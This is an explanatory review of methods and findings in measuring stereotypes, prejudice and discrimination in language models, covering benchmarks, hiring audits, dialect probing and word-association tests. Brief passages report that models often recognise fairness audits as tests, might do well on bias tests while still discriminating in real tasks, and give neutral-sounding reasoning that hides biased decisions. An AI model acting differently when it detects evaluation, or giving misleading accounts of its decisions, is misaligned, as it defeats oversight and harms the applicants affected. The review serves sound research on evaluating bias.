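Suppose one model answers "not known" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives 15 answers that fit the stereotype, and gives 5 that go against it. Its score is 0.10. Another model never answers "not known", and gives 55 answers that fit the stereotype and 45 that go against it. Its score is also 0.10, although it makes an unfounded claim about somebody every time. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside the score.

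The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 did badly on ambiguous stories. When the best model wrongly named someone, about 77 per cent of its answers fitted the stereotype. In one story about two students' rooms, it chose the obese student as the sloppy one 80 per cent of the time and never chose the other. When the stories gave enough information to answer, the models did much better, but they were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype.

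Some of the stereotypes in BBQ reflect real average differences. Older people, for example, do have more trouble hearing on average. But if a story gives no clue about which of two strangers misheard something, it is still a mistake to say which one did, just as it would be a mistake for Carter to assume from Ruth's age that she is slow.

Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a model is unbiased. The test has only about 25 story templates for most categories, and it covers stereotypes common in the English-speaking United States. Coverage is also uneven across the field. Davani and colleagues found 4,140 papers on language technology that mention stereotypes. Of these, 54 per cent mention gender, 26 per cent mention race and fewer than 16 per cent mention age.

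### Why one pair of sentences can mislead

Association tests directly measure the probabilities a model assigns to text. Many of them compare two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math", and treat the more probable one as the model's stereotype. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives the average log-probability of each ending, with numbers closer to zero meaning that the words are more probable.

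| | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

Both endings are more probable after "girls", so the higher probability of either one does not show that the model associates girls with being good or bad at maths. Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that it associates girls with being good at maths, and someone who looked only at the second would conclude the opposite.

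The solution is to check whether the gap between the groups changes when the attribute changes, which statisticians call an interaction. The gap between boys and girls is −0.33 for "good" and −0.48 for "bad", so the interaction is −0.33 − (−0.48), or +0.15. The positive sign means that the model links being good at maths with boys more than with girls, the reverse of what the first column suggested. The association is weak. Based on these figures, if the model had to choose between the two endings, it would choose "good" about 53 per cent of the time after "boys" and 49 per cent after "girls".

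Stepanova and colleagues tested nine versions of several models in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Depending on the model and language, 17 to 30 per cent of stereotypes produced a contradiction like the one about girls and maths. The Implicit Association Test has always compared two groups on two attributes. Early tests of language technology used the same design, but many later ones dropped the second attribute.

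Wording remains a problem even with the interaction. When Stepanova and colleagues ranked stereotypes by strength using two different sets of paraphrases, the rankings correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7. The results are also hard to interpret, much like those from Devine's students, who could list stereotypes they rejected. "Girls are bad at math" may be probable partly because people often quote it to disagree with it. A model can learn from its training text to give the sentence a high probability and still contradict the claim when asked about it.

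### The tone of text about groups

Suppose a researcher has a model write 200 references for bookkeepers who differ only in age, and readers who don't know the ages rate how favourable each reference is. If the references for 35-year-olds average 7.0 out of 10, those for 61-year-olds average 6.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5. This test resembles a measure of prejudice because it compares overall evaluations. But a single rating could miss a patronising tone. The model might call the older bookkeepers kind and loyal and the younger ones sharp, and both sets could still get the same average. Separate ratings for warmth and competence would reveal the difference.

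Tests for demeaning text have the same difficulty. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how a researcher might build one by choosing the groups, listing ways in which text can demean them, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease, and counting how often each occurs. In their own work in industry, they learned that one such list had left out calling disabled people "inspirational". The word sounds like a compliment, so a test for hostility would miss it, much as defining prejudice as antipathy leaves out benevolent sexism.

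Hostile text can also combine different parts of bias. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) outlines hate-based rhetoric that includes slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanising comparisons. A slur expresses contempt but need not make a claim about the group, whereas a negative stereotype can appear in polite prose. If a test counts these together, a model that produces many stereotypes and no slurs could get the same total as one that produces many slurs and no stereotypes.

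### Whether an AI system can be prejudiced

If prejudice is a feeling, a model without feelings cannot be prejudiced, even if it writes contemptuous text. Nobody knows for certain whether language models feel anything, so under this definition a test of a model's tone could not establish whether the model is prejudiced.

Defining prejudice by its function avoids the problem. Psychologists can't observe Carter's attitude to older people either, so they infer it from how he responds. On this view, a model is prejudiced against older people if it reliably evaluates them less favourably across many tasks, whatever is happening inside it. *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs* (Benosman, 2025) similarly defines racial bias in chatbots without mentioning feelings, as systematic and repeatable errors that reflect stereotypes and prejudices and could lead users to favour one group.

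Critics can object that calling a model prejudiced treats a computer program too much like a person. When people hear that someone is prejudiced, they expect a lasting attitude that will affect how that person votes, hires and chooses friends, and they usually blame the person for it. A model's answers to one set of prompts may not justify that expectation.

Benosman's results give this objection some support. ChatGPT-4o took three tests under each of 500 assigned personalities. One was a questionnaire adapted from McConahay's racism scale. In the other two, which were indirect, the model matched names such as Julia and Latisha with words, or gave tasks to characters with different names. Scores on repeats of the same test correlated at between 0.86 and 1, but scores on different tests correlated at less than 0.25. The high correlations are not very informative, because a program that receives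 the same prompt twice will often give the same answer. The low correlations mean that the model's questionnaire scores did little to predict its scores on the other tests. One test is therefore a poor basis for saying that a model has a general attitude to a group. But tests of human prejudice often give inconsistent results too, so the low correlations can't show that people have attitudes and models don't.

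The choice affects how to word a finding. Someone who accepts the functional view could write that a model "is prejudiced against older workers" if several different tests agreed. A critic would write that "the model wrote less favourable references for older bookkeepers than for younger ones with the same record". The critic's wording is better for the result of a single test because it is true on either view and describes what happened. The word "discrimination" is easier to apply because it doesn't require a feeling. Carter discriminated against Ruth by turning her away, even though Carter did so only because of the owner's rule.

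### Audits of decisions

In an early test, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, 2023) used a language model to write templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a loan. They filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and recorded the probability of a "yes" for each of the resulting 9,450 questions. Another version signalled race and gender only through names.

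Their discrimination score is the difference in log odds between a group and a 60-year-old white man:

score = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for the group − ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for the comparison person

Here p is the probability of "yes". If it is 0.50 for the comparison person and 0.45 for an 80-year-old, the score is about −0.2. A score can differ from zero even when no decision changes. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is about −0.75, but a system that always gives its more probable answer still answers "yes" for both.

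Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when only a name indicated it. Instructions to the model, including a statement that discrimination was illegal, removed most of the differences.

Tamkin and colleagues intended "yes" to be the better outcome for the person in all 70 scenarios, but people checked only 29 of them, according to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). Two of the unchecked scenarios asked whether to suspend somebody's account permanently and whether to block a caller. "Yes" was the worse outcome in both, so a model that treated a group harshly would have seemed to favour it. Two scenarios out of 70 would not change the averages much.

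More recent audits copy experiments in which economists send employers invented résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name, and the model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a callback. A similar test compared men and women. The table gives the differences in callback rates in percentage points, and a positive number means that white or male applicants got more callbacks.

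| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

For the large American employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, Gao and colleagues give a racial gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants, after adjusting for employer and type of job. The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was larger. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points for a small Llama model, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first reversed the old bias and then reduced the reversal. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't test what caused the change.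 A gap in favour of Black applicants is also discrimination in the non-moralised sense.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models showed more bias when a hiring task was more realistic. In a simple test with instructions not to discriminate, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. The researchers kept those instructions but added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for these decisions, so an employer who read it would not have found the bias.

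The largest recent study of whether the format of a question affects bias in models' answers found almost no difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side, so Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rate, accept or reject, and rank applicants who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in acceptances between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

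By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found bias in six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama and Qwen. The models gave women lower scores when a job advertisement used stereotypically masculine language about drive and independence, and gave applicants who were not white much lower scores when it used coded language that hinted at exclusion.

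### Why the audits disagree

Part of the explanation may be whether the model is given an applicant's group as a label or has to infer it from a name. *Linguistic Triggers* used explicit labels, and removing them showed that they caused most of the effect, while Gao and colleagues used only names. But labels can't explain the direction of the bias, because they also affected Claude 2.0 more than names did, and it favoured the groups that the models in *Linguistic Triggers* marked down. The two studies used different models and asked about different things, so either difference could be responsible.

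Another likely reason is that the prompts differed in realism. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, while Karvonen and Marks found bias only after adding details that a real employer would include. The newer models might also pass a test with those details, but results from plain prompts can't show whether they would.

Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for, 89 per cent of answers described a test of fairness or bias. When the applications varied in quality, only 2 per cent did. The models ranked the identical applications equal every time, but they also did so when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race in particular.

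Small features of an audit can matter as much as the applicants' race. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four people, whoever was listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest effect for any group, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore treat people unequally for a reason unrelated to bias against groups, and auditors who didn't vary the order could confuse the effects of order and group.

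The disagreement has legal consequences. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of a different model with different prompts would be weak evidence for either side in such a case.

### Whether associations predict decisions

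An association test is much quicker than an audit, so it would be useful if the strength of a model's stereotypes predicted how biased its decisions are. Researchers could check this by giving both kinds of test to many models and correlating the scores, as psychologists have done with the Implicit Association Test and human behaviour. The closest recent evidence comes instead from examining the internal workings of a few models.

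In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 and two other models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. Approval rates were the same for both groups. But the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an application, layer by layer, differed by group, and the difference grew through almost all the layers.

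To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it to individual applications. In some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Shifting applications towards one racial group changed many decisions, while shifting them towards the other changed few. The direction with the larger effect in Gemma 3 was the opposite of the one in Qwen2.5.

This is good evidence that equal decisions do not prove that a model ignores race. It is weaker evidence of a danger in ordinary use, because the researchers multiplied the natural difference by 5 to 40 before adding it. They also found that another AI system could rewrite the prompt, without asking for biased results, until the model's decisions disadvantaged applicants with Black names. Prompts that an employer or a bank writes innocently may or may not have this effect.

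Karvonen and Marks used the opposite kind of intervention. They identified the models' internal patterns that distinguish race and gender and set them to a midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates, previously as high as 12 points, fell below 2.5, so the models had been using information about the group in those decisions. This does not show that they relied on stereotypes, because information that an applicant is Black is not a stereotype about Black people. Neither study shows that a model's score on an association test would have predicted its decisions, so for now, finding out whether a system discriminates in hiring requires testing it on hiring decisions.

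### What a test score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues argued in 2021 that it was unclear what concept several popular tests of stereotyping were meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues apply this criticism to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections of stereotypical sentences. Both relied on a broad definition of a stereotype and on paid online workers to supply or judge examples. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group could be a stereotype. Philosophers disagree about this, so the workers probably did too. If they did, a single score would combine results based on different ideas of what a stereotype is.

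Wallach and colleagues say that evaluating AI is a measurement problem like those in the social sciences, and recommend defining the concept before building the test. "Bias against older workers", for example, is too vague to measure. A researcher could narrow it to "fewer callbacks for applicants over 60 than for applicants under 40 with the same record", then choose the résumés, prompts and scoring, and only then collect results. Critics could object to the definition without understanding the software. Writing a clear definition can be harder than it seems. When Agarwal and colleagues had an expert assess three detailed definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two written by AI and one based on published research, the expert gave all three 1 out of 5 for clarity.

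Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test's score does not simply reflect something other than what the test is meant to measure. Seshadri and colleagues found that some systems for matching résumés to jobs reacted about as much to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. A gap in scores between résumés with Black and white names might therefore show only that the system is sensitive to small changes of any kind. To check, researchers can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping one white name for another, and see whether the gap between groups is larger than the differences these changes produce.

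Tests of whether models recognise an audit can also fail this check. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models a list of possible purposes that included testing fairness, and the models chose that purpose for 70 per cent of the disguised audits. They also chose it for 74 per cent of similar requests in which every applicant came from the same group, because the list had suggested the answer.

A test can also wrongly count correct answers as biased, which will happen if it penalises every difference between groups. Ruth is 61 and may not need the same pension advice as a 35-year-old, so an assistant that ignored her age would serve her badly. Davani and colleagues give the example of a system that describes the Pope as a man, which is correct because only men can hold the office. Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models should be able to recognise such differences, an ability they call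 difference awareness. Test designers therefore have to decide in advance when a person's group is relevant. Ruth's age is relevant to advice about her pension, but not to whether she should get an interview.

### What developers report

Developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, documents released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, lists "bias and integrity" among the subjects of its standard safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model's performance on evaluations in this and other areas as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. It adds that the newer model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts.

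Tests of political even-handedness measure how a model treats opposing views, so they are closest to tests of tone. A model could write equally respectful essays for the left and the right and still give older applicants fewer interviews. An employer choosing a model to screen applicants would need results from a decision test, preferably one using the employer's own job advertisements and instructions.

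## Overt and covert bias in language models

AI researchers call bias overt when the input names a group, and covert when the input only signals it, for example through a dialect or a typical first name. A model that screens job applicants might treat an applicant fairly when her application gives her age as 61, but mark her down if she instead mentions that she learned bookkeeping on paper ledgers.

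Researchers often conflate this contrast with the one between direct and indirect tasks. In a direct task, researchers ask the model for an opinion about a group or a person. In an indirect task, the model pairs words or chooses between people, and researchers infer its associations from the result. Either kind of task can be used with either side of the first contrast.

| | Input names the group | Input only signals the group |
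|---|---|---|
| **Direct task** | How good are 61-year-olds with software? | How good with software is the person who wrote this letter about paper ledgers? |
| **Indirect task** | Write "old" or "young" after each of these words: quick, slow, clever, confused. | Two people wrote these letters. Which should run the new system, and which should do the filing? |

Researchers have used the term "implicit bias" for results from every cell of the table except the top left. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) describe implicit bias as subtle, unconscious and automatic. But one of their examples is the sentence "women cry", which is implicit only because it hints that women are weak without saying so.

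### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise technique, in which they play listeners recordings in two languages or dialects, sometimes by the same speaker, and ask what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States.

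They started with 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The adjectives came from the Princeton studies of stereotypes. The association between an adjective and the dialect is then:

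association = average of ln(probability after the African American English version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the word with the dialect. The input never mentions race. Because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things, the researchers repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

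The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 (2019 and 2020), GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). For some of these models, the table shows the five adjectives they linked most strongly with Black people when the input named Black people, and the five they linked most strongly with speakers of the dialect when it did not. The table also includes GPT-3, which the researchers used for a separate comparison.

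| | Input names Black people | Input is in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3 (2020) | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
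| GPT-4 (2023) | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4 gave only compliments when asked about Black people, but it showed bias when prompted with a dialect. This is strong evidence that tests naming the group can miss such bias.

Hofmann and colleagues also say that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people, including the Princeton students of the 1930s. This comparison is less secure, because the students picked words they thought typical of Black Americans, whereas the association score measures how much more probable a word is after one dialect than after the other. Suppose a model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.4 per cent after African American English and 0.2 per cent after standard English, and gives "loud" 6 and 5 per cent. "Dirty" gets the higher score, 0.69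 compared with 0.18, although the model would call the speaker of African American English loud 15 times as often as dirty. The researchers' list of the students' top five words also leaves out "superstitious", the most common choice.

A dialect can signal class, schooling or informality as well as race, just as a name can. To check whether the models marked down anything non-standard, the researchers tried Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither adequately explained the stereotypes. They also tested eight features of African American English one at a time, such as "finna" for "about to" and leaving out "is". Each produced some stereotyping, and texts with more of the features produced more. A general bias against non-standard writing is therefore an unlikely explanation, though class could still account for some of the effect.

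The method depends on good translations. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to housing decisions and to four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may differ from what Nigerians would write, although two native speakers checked them.

### Jobs and verdicts

To test whether the bias could affect decisions about people as well as the choice of adjectives, Hofmann and colleagues had the models match 84 occupations to the writers of the tweets. The jobs with the weakest links to African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, required a university degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of a job's link to the dialect accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

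An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the results of hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

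The conviction rates themselves mean very little, because nobody should be convicted over a tweet about bad dreams. The differences between the rates show that dialect alone can change a model's choice between two verdicts, but not how much dialect would matter in a real case, where the model would also have witness statements and forensic evidence. With that evidence, the influence of dialect in a few sentences might disappear, or might change the verdict only in close cases.

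### What human feedback changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from the older models partly because OpenAI trained them with human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. To see how this training affects stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was trained without it. They scored the top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to +2 (very favourable).

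| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Input names Black people | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Input is in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the overt and covert rows more than doubled, but only because the overt row improved. The small change in the covert row was not statistically significant, so human feedback doesn't seem to have made the covert stereotypes worse, though it made them easier to overlook. This evidence comes from one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

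GPT-4 is now an old model, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, ran a small replication with 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, had to choose three adjectives from a list of six. It chose "lazy" for 10 of the dialect sentences and 3 of the standard ones, and "intelligent" for 7 of the dialect sentences and 14 of the standard ones. When the only job options were software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect writers and 8 of the standard writers. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on the jobs.

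Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the pairs are inconsistent. One of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't", and some pairs differ only in a dropped "g". Others differ in tone as well as dialect, as with "exhausted" and "tired as hell". The results still suggest that covert dialect bias did not end with GPT-4.

### Naming the dialect and comparing side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, May 2026) found that naming the group often makes a model behave worse, although the contrast between GPT-4's compliments and its insults might suggest the opposite. The study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They saw either one tweet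 at a time or both versions together, and some prompts named the dialect.

The study reports a form of *d* that divides the average gap between paired ratings by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the standard version in each pair scores 0.3 points higher on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* is 0.6. A tiny gap can therefore produce a large *d* if it is nearly the same for every pair.

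When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored the standard version as more articulate (*d* of about 0.6 to 0.7) but barely more determined. Presenting both versions together increased most of the differences. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by about 52 per cent on average. The average gap in ratings also grew, so the increase in *d* didn't come only from more consistent ratings.

This result matters in practice because an employer who has a model rank applicants is also asking for comparisons. But the two tweets said the same thing, so the model had little except dialect to compare, while real applications also differ in experience and qualifications. The largest differences were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe writing at least as much as people, and the prompts asked about the tweet rather than its author. Calling a writer lazy goes well beyond the text,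 but a model that calls a tweet unsophisticated may be judging how formal it is.

Naming the dialect increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when the prompt contained both tweets, but reduced them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when it contained only one. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named Black people rather than a dialect and included no tweet. The later study kept the tweet and labeled its dialect, so the model had all the information from the covert test plus another cue.

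Two studies of other languages also found that naming a variety strengthens a model's associations. Bui and colleagues (2025) tested German dialects, and Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested Straattaal, a Dutch street slang with many words from Surinamese and Moroccan languages. One possible explanation for all these results is that developers have trained models to speak well of racial groups but have paid little attention to the names of dialects.

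Training directly against dialect bias has only partly worked. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the same score it had given the standard version. This reduced the differences on half of the traits when the model scored one tweet at a time. When it scored both versions together, the differences shrank on four traits and grew on eight.

### Pairing words

The other way to get past a model's polite answers is to change the task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which a journal published in 2025 under another title, adapted the Implicit Association Test. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, for example, and tells it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is:

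bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets all 7 wedding words and Ben gets all 7 office words, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. If Julia gets 3 of the wedding words and Ben gets 6 of the office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. This is the difference between Julia's share of the wedding words (3/7) and her share of the office words (1/7). A model that wrote "Julia" after every word would score 0, and one that completely reversed the stereotype would score −1.

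The formula printed in the paper instead divides by the number of words each name received. In the second example, Julia received 4 words and Ben 10, so that formula would give 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. But the paper's answer is 0.29, which matches the version above. Later researchers also describe that version.

Between March and May 2024, Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19, all except those involving Asian and Hispanic names. GPT-4 correctly answered "not known" to 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions in the BBQ bias benchmark. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all 8 pleasant words and "black" after all 8 unpleasant words.

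### Choosing between people

Bai and colleagues paired the word test with a decision task. In one version, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. In another, it wrote about a married couple, Julia and Ben, and tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. Together, the eight models favoured the more advantaged group on most topics, though less strongly than in the word test, and they refused to answer about a fifth of the time.

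GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. When it can approve both a Black candidate and a white candidate for the same executive job, it doesn't have to rank them. This result fits the later one with pairs of tweets, and it shows how much a forced choice can magnify a slight leaning. If a model gives a 52 per cent probability to the white candidate getting the better job and always takes the more probable option, it will choose the white candidate every time.

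The word test predicted the decisions to some extent. Each one-point rise in GPT-4's score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. For example, a 50 per cent chance of such a decision at a score of 0 would rise to about 73 per cent at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have matched its decision to the word pairs it had just written. If so, the word test would be much worse at predicting decisions made separately.

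### Switching on reasoning

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gave the word test to four model families with and without this reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and running each test 50 times. The table shows the average scores.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
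|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (April 2025) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

With reasoning switched on, the share of words Claude sorted according to the stereotype fell from about 79 to 59 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. This result is more informative than the other large drop, from GPT-4.1 to o3, because those are separate models that may differ in other ways, while the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. Llama had no such switch, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

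Reasoning seems to affect models' answers about social groups in particular, rather than word associations of every kind, perhaps because developers have trained models to be careful about these groups. Apsel and Jones tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with words for good or bad things. People "restore" peace and health, for example, but "cause" damage and illness. The models tended to pair "restore" and similar words with pleasant words, and reasoning made no significant difference.

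Apsel and Jones leave open whether the reasoning models' lower scores mean that they are less biased or only that they do better on this test. If a model's reasoning identifies the task as a bias test, the model could mix up its answers and still favor one applicant over another in a hiring task. Ullasci and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting also reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, but their prompt included an instruction to check for dialect bias, which may have contributed more to the reduction than the reasoning did.

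### Whether forced pairing measures bias

Unlike BBQ, the word test does not let a model answer "not known". A model that follows the instructions has to put "black" or "white" after "horrible", and it can look unbiased only by answering more or less at random. The test could therefore partly measure how well the model infers what kind of sorting the researcher seems to want.

People seem to do this too. Oldenhof and colleagues gave 40 Dutch adults a version of the word test in which they matched slang and standard words with names such as Mohamed and Martijn. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 tests people assigned every slang word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other. They had probably noticed the two categories and applied a rule. The sorting also needn't reflect a mistaken belief, since the slang did develop among migrant communities.

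*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason for caution. It compares two 2024 versions of Llama 3 70B, one from before and one from after the model was trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

| | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with statements linking "black" with bad things | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

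This looks like the pattern with human feedback and dialect, except that here the indirect result got worse. When the prompt specified that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as without that detail. But the trained model paired a typically Black name, such as DeShawn, with the bad word only 38.5 per cent of the time, a leaning in the other direction.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained model no longer represented "black" as a race in ambiguous prompts, so the prompts didn't trigger its safeguards. In support of this, they found that replacing a smaller version's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a prompt about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. But if they are right, much of the 91.4 per cent isn't evidence of racial bias. A model could learn to pair the colour with unpleasant words from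 phrases such as "black mood" and "black market". Apsel and Jones's results also suggest this, because reasoning made the least difference to "dark" and "light", which have many meanings unrelated to skin.

The rise from 64.1 per cent may also partly reflect better instruction-following. A model without instruction training often does a sorting task badly, and haphazard answers pull the figure towards 50. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found higher scores in larger models, but the smallest may just have been worse at the task. Matched guise probing largely avoids this problem because it measures the probability the model assigns to each word, without giving it a task.

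Bai and colleagues still recommend the word test as a first sign of where to look. They don't think the ideal score is necessarily zero, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. But a high score for typically Black names and words about crime would be a good reason to test the model on bail decisions, even though it wouldn't show what the results would be.

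### How far the analogy with people goes

In both people and models, an indirect test can find associations that direct questions miss. These associations may also have a similar origin, since people may pick them up from things they often see together, and a language model learns which words tend to appear together in its training text.

The tests used on people and on models are much less alike. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when the correct answers are obvious. The word test for models has no correct answers and ignores speed. Bai and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two sets of scores. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, propose giving people and models the same task. Both respond to a cue word with words associated with it, and the researchers build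 a network from the answers and simulate how activating one word spreads to others. This would make the scores comparable, but similar scores could still come from very different processes.

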